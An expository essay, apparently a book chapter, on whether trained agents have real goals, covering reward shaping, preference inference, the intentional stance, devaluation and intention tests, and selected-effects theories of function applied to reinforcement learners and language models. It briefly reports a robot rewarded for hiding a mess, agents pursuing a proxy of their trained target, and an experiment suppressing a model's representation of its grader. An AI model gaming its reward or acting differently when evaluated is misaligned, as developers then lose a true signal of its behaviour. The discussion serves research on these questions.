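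The robot that treats reward as evidence can still be misled by bad rewards. If its developers mistakenly reward hiding the mess more than cleaning it, the robot may conclude that hiding is better. But it could later find reasons to think the signal was wrong and change its mind. It would also have a reason to avoid irreversible actions while it was unsure. The robot that values reward itself couldn't discover such a mistake, because it doesn't treat reward as evidence of what is valuable.

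## Whether there is a fact about which goal an agent has

The mouse finds its way to the upper right corner of mazes it has never seen, so it is natural to say that it is pursuing the corner, but someone else could say that it is pursuing the place where cheese usually is. Pursuing the corner may be a fact about the mouse, or only an observer's choice of description. This matters because an agent can't fail by the standard of the goal it pursues unless it has one.

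### Rewards that differ only on paper

Some of the freedom in describing goals is trivial, such as the choice between a reward of 1 and a reward of 10 for the coin in the corridor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a less obvious change is equally harmless. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, called a *potential*, to each state. Then add this *shaping term* to the reward for every step from a state *s* to the next state *s′*:

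$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole attempt, almost everything cancels:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, provided that Φ is zero in states where an attempt ends. All policies that start in the same state lose the same amount, so which policies are best doesn't change.

Suppose the coin is in cell 7 of the corridor, γ is still 0.9 and there is no time limit. Let each cell's potential be its value under the best policy, so cell 6 has a potential of 1, cell 5 has 0.9, cell 4 has 0.81 and cell 3 has 0.729. Cell 7 has a potential of 0 because the attempt ends there.

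| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 (coin) | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| 5 to 6 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 4 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 ≈ −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 4 to 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 ≈ −0.15 | −0.15 |

Under the new reward, touching the coin earns nothing and every step to the left earns a negative reward. From cell 4, the return for "go right" falls from 0.81 to 0, and the return for stepping left once and then going right falls from about 0.66 to about −0.15, both drops of 0.81. One observer could say that the agent is trying to get the coin, and another that it is trying not to step left. If they mean these two reward functions, they rank every policy the same way.

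The condition about final states is necessary. If cell 7 had a potential of −2 and every other cell had 0, touching the coin would earn 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so the agent would do better to avoid it.

Ng and colleagues also showed that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other kind of change to the reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on their paper, quotes a report of an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle. Its developers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

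Watching an agent learn may not reveal which reward it received. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaping rewards based on a potential function with one that receives none but starts with value estimates based on the same function. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and under a broad range of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable.

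None of this is a reason to doubt that the agent has a definite goal. If rewards get their meaning from the preferences they express, as Abel and Ho hold, the two reward functions describe one goal, much as "ten miles" and "sixteen kilometres" describe one distance. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity about a reward is harmless when all the candidate rewards lead to the same result for the intended use.

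An observer who turns the new reward into a rule of thumb, such as "steps to the left are bad", describes a different goal. The rule fits the table only because the coin is in cell 7. If the coin were in cell 1, an agent that follows the rule would behave differently from one that wants the coin, so the two goals have different success conditions.

### Agents that might be bad at getting what they want

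Tests cannot fully determine an agent's goal without an assumption about how rational the agent is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) is about machines that infer what people want by watching what they do. It splits an agent into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p* that turns *R* into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with an observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

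For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes them compatible. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Here are four explanations of an agent that walks straight to cell 7:

| What it wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To reach cell 7 | It picks the best policy |
| To avoid cell 7 | It picks the worst policy |
| To take whatever step it in fact takes in each state | It picks the step with the highest immediate reward |
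| Nothing | It follows the same policy whatever the reward |

More varied tests won't eliminate any of these, because one can extend each to fit whatever the agent does next. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with two milder kinds of ambiguity. Rescaling a reward doesn't change what the agent prefers, and watching an agent in enough environments resolves most of the remaining ambiguity if the agent always acts optimally.

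An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair, and they argue that this doesn't help:

1. Given any compatible pair, a very short program can work out the policy by applying the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a very short program can construct the pairs in the last two rows of the table. So those pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.
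3. Given the pair a sensible person would choose, a very short program can reverse both the reward and the planner. So "wants to avoid cell 7 and is perfectly bad at it" is about as simple as "wants to reach cell 7 and is good at it".

The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, though nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about rewards or planners that observation can't supply. People must share some of these assumptions, because we often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

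This casts less doubt on the mouse's goal than it seems to, because the definition of a pursued goal already excludes an agent that hates cell 7 and unfailingly walks there. The definition does assume competence, but that assumption is part of what we mean by a goal, not a guess about the agent's hidden nature. A "hatred" of cell 7 that always takes the agent there has none of the effects that would make it a hatred. That leaves the last two rows, which represent the sceptic's view that the agent has a policy but no goal worth the name. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer also has only behaviour to go on, whereas the developers of a trained network can examine the network itself.

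### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances an observer can take toward a system, as Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) explain in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. From the *physical stance*, we look at the system's physical properties, and from the *design stance*, at how it is designed to work. From the *intentional stance*, we credit it with beliefs and desires and expect it to act rationally given them. On Dennett's view, a system has goals if the intentional stance is a useful way for an observer to predict and explain what it does.

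To predict the mouse's route using the physical stance, we would have to track the electrons in a computer chip. Using the design stance, we would have to multiply a great many numbers. Using the intentional stance, we assume that the mouse wants to be in the corner and can find the way, and we can predict its route through a new maze in seconds. The intentional stance gains us little for a thermostat, because a description of its mechanism is about as short as a description of what it wants.

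Whether predictions made from the intentional stance come true doesn't depend on the observer's choice to adopt it. Predictions based on "it wants cheese" are wrong when the cheese isn't in the corner. Dennett also held that the patterns visible from the intentional stance are real, so someone who calculated the path of every particle but ignored those patterns would miss something. His position is therefore closer to realism than the word "stance" suggests.

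One difficulty is that the usefulness of attributing a goal depends on who is predicting. A being that could run the mouse's network in its head could predict the mouse without attributing a goal to it, but the mouse would presumably still have one. Dennett can answer that the pattern is there for anyone who looks. But then the pattern makes the attribution true, and its usefulness only explains why we are interested in it.

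### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, take Dennett's approach to mean that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They conclude that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure". In their view, a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

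Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is goal-directed towards something to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it is optimising for that thing. They imagine a mouse in a maze without any cheese. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random can't be distinguished from one that wants cheese. The same happens if the maze contains a black hole that swallows the mouse wherever it goes. With two mice, each one's best move may depend on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects, so calculating the best moves quickly becomes unmanageable.

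These cases show that behaviour is sometimes uninformative, which is a weaker conclusion than that there is no fact about which goal an agent has. A hungry person in an empty kitchen still wants food, even if nothing they do there shows it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure is zero for any outcome that the system can't affect, which is correct because the system's behaviour then provides no evidence about whether it has that goal.

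The problem of *granularity* is harder. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any cheese do? Would it still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later, or if someone separated out the proteins? However precisely an observer describes the goal, someone can ask whether one more condition is part of it, so no series of tests can answer all such questions.

A goal can be definite in some respects and indefinite in others. A man with "butter" on his shopping list may have no view about the brand. If so, there is no fact about which brand he is looking for, but there is a fact that he isn't looking for margarine.

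Identifying an agent's goal by looking inside it is also hard, because two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then trained another program, a *probe*, to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance, and they suggest that goals are not directly encoded in weights.

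The experiment supports little of that conclusion. The networks sorted points into classes and didn't act in an environment, so their "goals" were goals only in a thin sense. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the probes might have caused the failure. Shuffling a network's internal units together with their connections also changes its weights without changing what it does, so raw weights are an awkward place to look for its goal. Giving the networks points to sort would be a more natural way to find out which task each had learned.

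### Relative to a frame of reference

Abel and colleagues reach a related conclusion about agency in general. They take an agent to be a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior in light of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

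The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is the easiest case to see. A stick in a person's hand could count as part of either, depending on what the person is doing with it. The goal condition matters more here. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. To exclude such goals, we need a principle for deciding which goals count as meaningful, such as Dennett's test of usefulness. Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary, though they leave open which principles are defensible. Their argument is philosophical, and they have not yet defined reference frames mathematically.

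Something can be relative to a frame and still be a fact. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and anyone can check both. Likewise, once we have decided that a meaningful goal is one the system can reach by different routes and can fail to reach, it is a fact that the mouse has such a goal and the rock doesn't.

The word "arbitrary" is also stronger than the argument supports. Abel and colleagues show that attributing goals requires some principle that the behaviour doesn't supply, but not that all such principles are equally good. If a principle credits rocks with goals, we can't use it to explain why the mouse takes detours and the rock doesn't.

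### Taking away the value of the outcome

Anyone who thinks goals are real features of agents should be able to say how to detect them. Psychologists who study animals use a test called *devaluation*. After a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar, the experimenters make the sugar unattractive, for example by giving it to the rat somewhere else along with something that makes it ill. When the rat returns to the lever, it should press less if it was pressing to get sugar, but carry on if it was pressing out of habit. The difference has to appear before the rat presses the lever and tastes the sugar again, because otherwise new learning could explain it. Abel and Ho describe a version in which a rat looks for water in a maze. If the water moves and the rat needs very little training to stop visiting the old place, that counts as evidence of a goal.

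Changing the reward can't affect a frozen policy, so developers have to make the outcome worthless in a way the agent can observe. Langosco and colleagues in effect did this by adding surplus keys to their chest-opening game, and the agent collected them anyway.

The result is ambiguous because an agent that ignores devaluation may be acting from habit or may value the thing for its own sake, so devaluation is most informative when behaviour changes. If the agent finds another way to the keys when its usual route is blocked, the second explanation becomes more likely.

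### Guaranteeing the outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues propose a test that works by giving the agent what it seems to want. An agent intends to cause an outcome *o* with its policy π if some alternative policy π̂ would be at least as good for it once *o* was certain to happen anyway:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U \mid o \text{ guaranteed}]$$

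Here *U* is the agent's utility. Suppose an agent in cell 4 walks right and reaches the coin, for a utility of 0.81. If someone were going to hand it the coin at the same moment wherever it went, walking left would also give it 0.81, so it intended to get the coin. If its walk also switches on a lamp, the lamp is a side effect, because guaranteeing the lamp wouldn't make walking left any better.

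The full definition also covers agents that act for several reasons at once. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and she would keep her money if she were going to get only one of these. The three outcomes together pass the test, though none does alone. The definition requires the smallest set that passes, so it excludes outcomes that don't affect her decision, such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

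This version refers to the agent's own beliefs and utility, which an observer can't see. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, which fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. The agent in CoinRun kept going even when the coin was directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its policy. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change its policy, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

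Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an older language model. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The researchers count this as evidence that the model intended the user to get medical help. In another case, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopping if the user mentioned a banana and continuing if the user suggested an apple.

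The test gave a misleading result in one case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the extra sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Often the only way to guarantee an outcome for a language model is to mention it in the prompt, and the mention can itself change the model's behaviour.

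Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions of their definition agree if the agent would act optimally under every such intervention and departs from its default only when it gains by doing so. The problem of irrational agents therefore arises here too, because we can infer what an agent intends from the behavioural test only if we already assume that it is good at getting what it wants. The test also attributes intentions to a wide range of systems, as they acknowledge. For example, it implies that a thermostat that turns off the heating when sunshine warms the room intended the room to be warm.

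### The cat at the mousehole

Philosophers have been trying for much longer to define goals by what a system *would* do, and they have collected counterexamples. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, traces the attempts to the 1940s, when engineers were building thermostats and target-seeking missiles. On one influential theory, a system has a goal if its behaviour is *plastic* (it reaches the same outcome from different starting points) and *persistent* (it compensates for disturbances along the way). This is close to the standard by which the mouse has a pursued goal.

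A cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse appears. Since the cat never catches anything, its actual behaviour doesn't show whether it was after a mouse or a bird. The natural repair is to say that its goal is a mouse if it would have caught a mouse that appeared. Tugby describes several ways in which this can go wrong:

- The moment a mouse appeared, the owner would offer the cat some salmon, and it would lose interest in the mouse. It was still waiting for a mouse.
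- A bird of prey tries to kill, but strange shadows confuse it, so it only ever wounds. It behaves just as if wounding were its goal.
- If a bowl of cream appeared, the cat would go for that. It wasn't crouching there for cream.

The definition is hard to fix by adding that the cat would catch the mouse unless something interfered, because nobody can list every possible interference. If "interference" means whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the definition becomes trivial.

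A known partial remedy for the salmon case is to require that the agent's relevant inner properties stay the same during the test. Freezing a network's weights mostly meets this requirement. Freezing them doesn't help with GPT-4 and the explosive, because the model's context changed during the test even though its weights didn't.

Tugby suggests that the cat may be disposed to chase a mouse *because* it has the goal, so that facts about what it would do are symptoms of the goal and don't constitute it. Goal-directedness would then be a real power of a complex system, which the system could have without ever achieving anything. This view has problems, including how to account for goals that are impossible to achieve, and it doesn't tell us how to find out which power a system has. But the counterexamples count only against definitions. A doctor can diagnose measles from a rash even though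 other things cause rashes and some patients don't get one. Similarly, seeing how a system responds when an outcome is devalued or guaranteed can provide good evidence of a goal without defining what it is to have one.

### Changing the goal from inside

If a goal is a real state of a network, changing that state should change the behaviour to match. Researchers could look in the mouse's network for activity that varies with its destination, alter that activity to correspond to the lower left corner, and run the mouse in new mazes. If the mouse then took whatever turns led to that corner, including detours, that would be strong evidence that the altered state was guiding it. If it merely got lost, that would show only that the mouse needs the activity to navigate. In a related experiment on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic changed the model's behaviour by suppressing a representation of the grader,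 although suppressing a state provides weaker evidence than redirecting it would.

Such a search could fail even if the agent has a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of real mice whose brain cells tracked how far they had progressed through a task, so the mice did not need to represent the goal. An agent might likewise get to the corner by always knowing which step brings it closer. Its behaviour would still be organised around the corner, but no single part of the network would represent the corner.

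### What language models prefer

The dispute about whether goals are real has become practical with language models, because researchers can ask them what they prefer. An experimenter has a model choose between many pairs of outcomes and fits scores to its choices, as Brown and Young did with their maze agents. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. In the same year, Ariba Khan and colleagues found that models' stated preferences shift with the format of the question.

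Both findings can be true. Suppose a model has no preferences and always picks the option listed first. If the experimenter always lists A before B and B before C, the model will choose A over B, B over C and A over C, which looks coherent. If the experimenter lists each pair in both orders, the model will choose A over B exactly half the time, which shows that its choices depend only on position.

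Now suppose another model picks A over B 90% of the time when A comes first and 70% of the time when A comes second. Its answers also shift with the format, but it usually picks A in either order. On the log-odds scale, the figures are about 2.2 and 0.85. Their average, about 1.5, is the preference for A, and the order of the options adds or subtracts about 0.7. Whether a shift with format undermines a preference depends on how large the two effects are relative to each other. If the model had picked A only 10% of the time when A came second, the average would have been zero, and the order alone would have explained its choices.

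Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position*, on more general grounds, that agents built on language models lack stable goals. They point out that these models keep no record between conversations, give different answers to the same prompt, react strongly to small changes in wording, and interact with the world only through text.

Some of these features count more than others against having goals. The frozen corridor agent also has no memory, yet it heads for the same place every time. Random variation is compatible with stable preferences as long as the frequencies are stable. Sensitivity to wording counts more, because a goal that disappears when someone rephrases the question can't organise behaviour across many situations.

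Perrier and Bennett also observe that several agents can run on the same model, which makes it hard to say where one ends and another begins. Here, which goal we attribute depends on where we draw the boundary. When Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", the model together with its instructions behaved as if it had that goal. The model alone did not, since different instructions would have given it a different goal. We can't say what GPT-4 wants until we specify whether we mean the model alone or the model with its instructions, but then the tests apply as before.

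Stated preferences are only part of the evidence. An agent that reliably says it prefers A to B might do nothing to bring A about. A better test would be to give the agent a task in which it can get A only by changing its plan halfway through, and see whether it does.

### Several candidates, or none

Several goals may fit the evidence about an agent, but that doesn't mean none of them is the agent's goal. Similarly, if two suspects fit everything found at the scene of a crime, it doesn't follow that nobody did it. People often move from the first claim about goals to the second without noticing.

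To choose between candidate goals, researchers must test the agent where those goals would lead to different behaviour, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the cheese out of the corner. To find out whether the agent has any goal at all, they must obstruct it and see whether it changes its behaviour to reach some outcome despite the obstruction. The mouse has passed such a test, but the agent in CoinRun has not.

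The mouse might be pursuing either the corner or the place farthest from the start, if the two have always coincided. If researchers separate them and the mouse reliably goes to the corner, then there was a fact all along about which it was pursuing, and the earlier evidence was insufficient to reveal it. If the mouse goes to one place in some mazes and the other in the rest, with no pattern that anyone can find, there may be no such fact. Even then, it wasn't pursuing cheese, and a mouse that got stuck in a dead end halfway would have failed to reach either place.

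## Standards of success that come from a history of training

By the tests described so far, the mouse's goal depends on what it would do if someone blocked its path or moved its destination. Other philosophers hold that the process that produced a behaviour can set a standard for it, much as a heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood is the reason animals have hearts. Training is such a process, so this approach might give a trained agent a standard that doesn't depend on how an observer chooses to describe the agent.

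### What hearts are for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. According to the leading explanation in the philosophy of biology, a feature's function is its *selected effect*, the effect that explains why natural selection preserved it. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, while the noise made no difference. Ruth Millikan developed a theory of this kind in 1984 and used it to explain how thoughts and sentences can have meaning.

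In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) lists three things that a selected effects theory does. It separates functions from lucky accidents. Noses hold up glasses, but that isn't their function because they didn't evolve for it. The theory also explains why a feature exists. If stripes evolved because they deter biting flies, that function explains why zebras aren't a single colour. Finally, the theory makes sense of malfunction. A broken arm still has a function it can't perform, because the function depends on the past. Functions aren't moral standards, so a heart's malfunction doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything.

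Learning, like natural selection, can preserve things because of their effects. A rat that gets a food pellet when it presses a lever will press it more often. Garson thinks lever-pressing can acquire a function in this way, even though rats never evolved to press levers. On his theory, a trait's function is whatever activity caused it to reproduce or persist better than the alternatives in a population. Synapses, the connections between brain cells, don't reproduce, but a brain keeps some and loses others, so they too can acquire new functions during an animal's life.

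Some things persist because of their effects without having a function. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. A single leak isn't part of such a population, but the corridor agent's habits are. In cell 6, whatever makes the agent more likely to step right makes it less likely to step left, and vice versa.

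Garson offers his theory only for living things. Nicholas Shea, a philosopher of cognitive science, has a related account that extends more easily to machines. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that Shea recognises three processes that can stabilise a behaviour and so determine what counts as success: natural selection, contributing to the system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. Machine learning is an obvious example of learning from feedback.

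### Dretske's conditions for action

Having a function isn't enough for being an agent, because hearts have functions too. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to say what more an agent needs. He held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that this requires learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's conditions for an output to count as an action:

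1. Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce that kind of output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird pecks at a red pellet and likes the taste. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck when that state occurs. If the state had not coincided with red pellets, pecking in response to it would not have brought the bird food it liked. So the connection between the state and the pellets helps to explain why the state now causes pecking. Dretske counts the state as a simple belief that there are red pellets ahead.

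Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could set it up just as well. One answer is that without the learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin accepts the requirement, though he thinks a full defence of it needs more than this.

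He himself objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It learned by *supervised learning*, in which a training program shows the network a picture, compares its answer with the correct label and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Some pattern of activity in the network comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and the network learns to answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it seems to have a function but no goal, like the heart.

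### Learning from what happens next

AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training wouldn't account for such an effect even if there were one. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect the situations it meets later, and the learning algorithm accounts for those effects.

Butlin argues that a system has a goal only if the process that produces its outputs is sensitive to their *instrumental value*, their value as a means to something later. The process must include learning and use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to increase some kind of feedback (reward, in reinforcement learning) over whole episodes.

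His main example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. Its inputs were the pixels on the screen, and its reward was the game score. An action in such a game may score nothing at once but put the player where points are available. DQN learns about this by keeping an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, it calculates the *temporal-difference error*:

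$$\delta = R + \gamma\,Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here *R* is the reward it has just received, *s′* is the new state, and *a′* is the action with the highest estimate there. In the simplest version, the algorithm then multiplies δ by a fraction, the *learning rate*, and adds the result to the old estimate. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, compares this to forecasting Saturday's weather on Monday, then using Tuesday's forecast to correct Monday's without waiting for Saturday.

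Suppose the coin is in cell 7 of the corridor, γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5 and all the estimates start at zero. By luck, the agent walks straight from cell 4 to the coin in each of its first three episodes.

In the first episode, the steps from cells 4 and 5 produce no error, because they bring no reward and lead to cells where the estimates are still zero. The step from cell 6 onto the coin brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the error is 1 and the estimate for stepping right from cell 6 rises to 0.5.

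In the second episode, the step from cell 5 still earns no reward, but it now leads to a cell with an estimate of 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the estimate for stepping right from cell 5 rises by half of that, to 0.225.

| After episode | Right from cell 4 | Right from cell 5 | Right from cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | about 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
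| Many | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Nothing in AlexNet's training corresponds to that 0.225. The agent received no reward for stepping right from cell 5, and the estimate rose only because the step took it to cell 6. If a trapdoor had opened before the second episode and sent the agent back to cell 1 whenever it stepped right from cell 5, the estimate would have stayed at zero.

An algorithm can be sensitive to instrumental value without passing credit back one step at a time. It can record the total reward that follows each action over many episodes and favour the actions with the best averages. Or it can learn a model of the environment and use it to look ahead. Butlin counts both kinds of system as agents, and adds in a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), that systems that look ahead using a model may reasonably count as acting for reasons.

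### Frozen agents, mimics and language models

Butlin counts DQN as an agent even if developers freeze its network after training so it can no longer learn, because its actions still result from the right kind of learning. An untrained network that acts at random isn't yet an agent, even if it is about to learn. It becomes one gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

Developers could also record what the trained corridor agent does in every cell and train a second network to imitate it by supervised learning. The mimic would walk to the coin exactly as the original does, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. The mimic learned to step right in cell 5 because the label for cell 5 was "right". The trapdoor would have changed what the original learned, but the mimic would still have learned "right" from the old labels. Instrumental value explains the labels, but it played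 no part in the mimic's learning.

The mimic's habits might still have functions. On Millikan's theory, something can have a function because it is a copy of things that selection preserved, so one could argue that the mimic's habit of stepping right inherits its function from the original. By Butlin's standard, the habit would then be like the heart, which has a function but no goal.

A large language model begins its training by predicting the next word in existing texts. Its guesses don't change those texts, so this training can't teach it to choose a word for what that word will make possible later. When people use the model to write, software adds each new word to the input, so the model's outputs do affect its later inputs. But the model never learned to exploit that effect, so Butlin concludes that it isn't an agent.

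Many language models then go through reinforcement learning, and it is less clear whether this training meets Butlin's conditions. If each word is an action, the training seems to meet them, because each word changes the input for the next. If the whole reply is one action, the training looks like a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a system learns which of several levers gives the most reward but pulling one doesn't change its situation. Butlin says that systems for solving bandit problems are generally not agents. Whether a chatbot that learned from single replies has a goal therefore seems to depend on whether we treat each word or the whole reply as an action.

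### When the agent fails by its own goal

The goal that Butlin's account assigns to an agent is greater reward over episodes. This can differ from what the developers intended. The robot that hides the mess, for example, is doing very well by its own goal. But the goal can't differ from the reward that trained the agent. (Strictly, the reward signal is what matters. If a faulty sensor had rewarded the corridor agent for reaching the right-hand wall, its goal would have included something that the specified reward does not.)

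When the coin is in cell 1 and the corridor agent walks right, it earns no reward, so it fails by the goal it has on Butlin's account. But it succeeds by its pursued goal if that goal is the right-hand end.

These verdicts concern different things, so they don't contradict each other. Even an agent that steps right purely from habit can have a goal in Butlin's sense. He cautions that he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed rather than habitual.

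Each notion is useful for a different purpose. To predict where the mouse will go in a new maze, we need to know that it heads for the corner rather than for whatever earns reward. To explain why running to an empty corner counts as a malfunction, we need to know what its training rewarded.

A goal that comes from history can also become outdated while the behaviour it produced continues. On some versions of the selected-effects theory, only recent selection counts, which is why an emu's small wings no longer have the function of flight. The agents that Brown and Young trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still preferred blue things afterwards. If only the second stage counts, their preference for blue has lost its function, as the emu's wings have, though it still affects where the agents go.

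### The frog, the fly and the coin

Training preserved the corridor agent's tendency to go right, but it isn't obvious what for. It could have been for reaching the wall, touching the coin or getting reward, since these always came together in training.

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in frogs. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its natural habitat are mostly flies. Suppose it swallows a small, dark pellet that someone flicked past it. If the function of snapping is to catch food, the frog has failed, but if the function is to catch small, dark, moving things, it has succeeded. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine which description is correct, because whenever snapping at one was useful, so was snapping at the other.

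The standard reply uses Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* something and selection *for* it. Sober's example is a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through holes and only the smallest reach the bottom. If the smallest balls are all green, there is selection *of* green balls but *for* smallness, because a ball's size determines whether it gets through. Similarly, there was selection *of* hearts that thump, but the selection was *for* pumping.

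This rules out reaching the wall as the agent's standard of success. The coin and the wall were always together in training, but only touching the coin caused the reward. If the coin had been missing, reaching the wall would have earned nothing.

This distinction doesn't always single out one effect as the function, because selection often works through a chain of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a gene that alters an antelope's haemoglobin so that its blood takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then live on higher ground, where it finds better pasture, and so stays healthier and has more young. All of these effects helped to preserve the gene, so none is a side effect like the thumping of a heart. In the frog's case, spotting something small and dark and eating something nutritious are both links in the chain.

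In the corridor, the chain runs:

stepping right → arriving in cell 7 → touching the coin → reward of 1 → higher estimates

When the coin is in cell 1, the agent achieves the first two and none of the rest. If the agent's function is to arrive in cell 7, its walk still succeeded.

Philosophers choose between links in different ways. Karen Neander argues that the frog's visual system represents something small, dark and moving, because the system can't respond to nutritional value and so can't have been selected for responding to it. Williams reports that Shea thinks the frog's *task* is to catch flies or nutritious objects, because the habit of snapping at small, dark, flying things would not have lasted unless they had tended to be food. Both answers can be right, since what the frog's visual system represents can differ from what counts as success for the frog.

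Neander also orders links by which was a means to which, and in the corridor this favours the later links. Training preserved the habit of arriving in cell 7 because that led to the coin, and it reinforced touching the coin only because that led to reward. Butlin has a reason to stop at reward, because the learning rule works to increase reward, and the changes in the estimates shrink towards zero as the estimates become accurate. This is a reply to the objection that reward was in turn a means to higher estimates.

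Garson says that the function of a reinforced behaviour is to produce the reward, which for a rat is food. For an agent trained to reach a coin, "reward" could mean either the coin or the number that the coin produces. The number seems the better candidate because the coin was only a means to it. A false reading of 1 would have reinforced the agent's behaviour without any coin. But a deployed agent whose weights are frozen usually receives no numbers, so it would fail by this standard even when it touched the coin. If the goal is instead the kind of outcome that the developers rewarded, the frozen agent can still succeed, but we then need a reason to choose that outcome over the number as the goal. An agent that walks away from the coin fails on either reading.

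### True answers and approved answers

The same problem affects what counts as a good answer from a language model. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news hasn't spread, and a language model trained before the change still gives Warsaw as the capital. That answer is correct if the model's task is to predict the next word in human writing, because most people would still write "Warsaw", but it is wrong if the task is to answer questions truthfully.

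Williams thinks the model's training determines its task. Learning to predict text stabilises probable answers, whether or not they are true. Later, reviewers compare answers by standards such as helpfulness and honesty. A second network learns to predict their judgements, and its scores are the reward. Williams argues that this training selects against false answers because they are false, so the model acquires the task of giving true ones.

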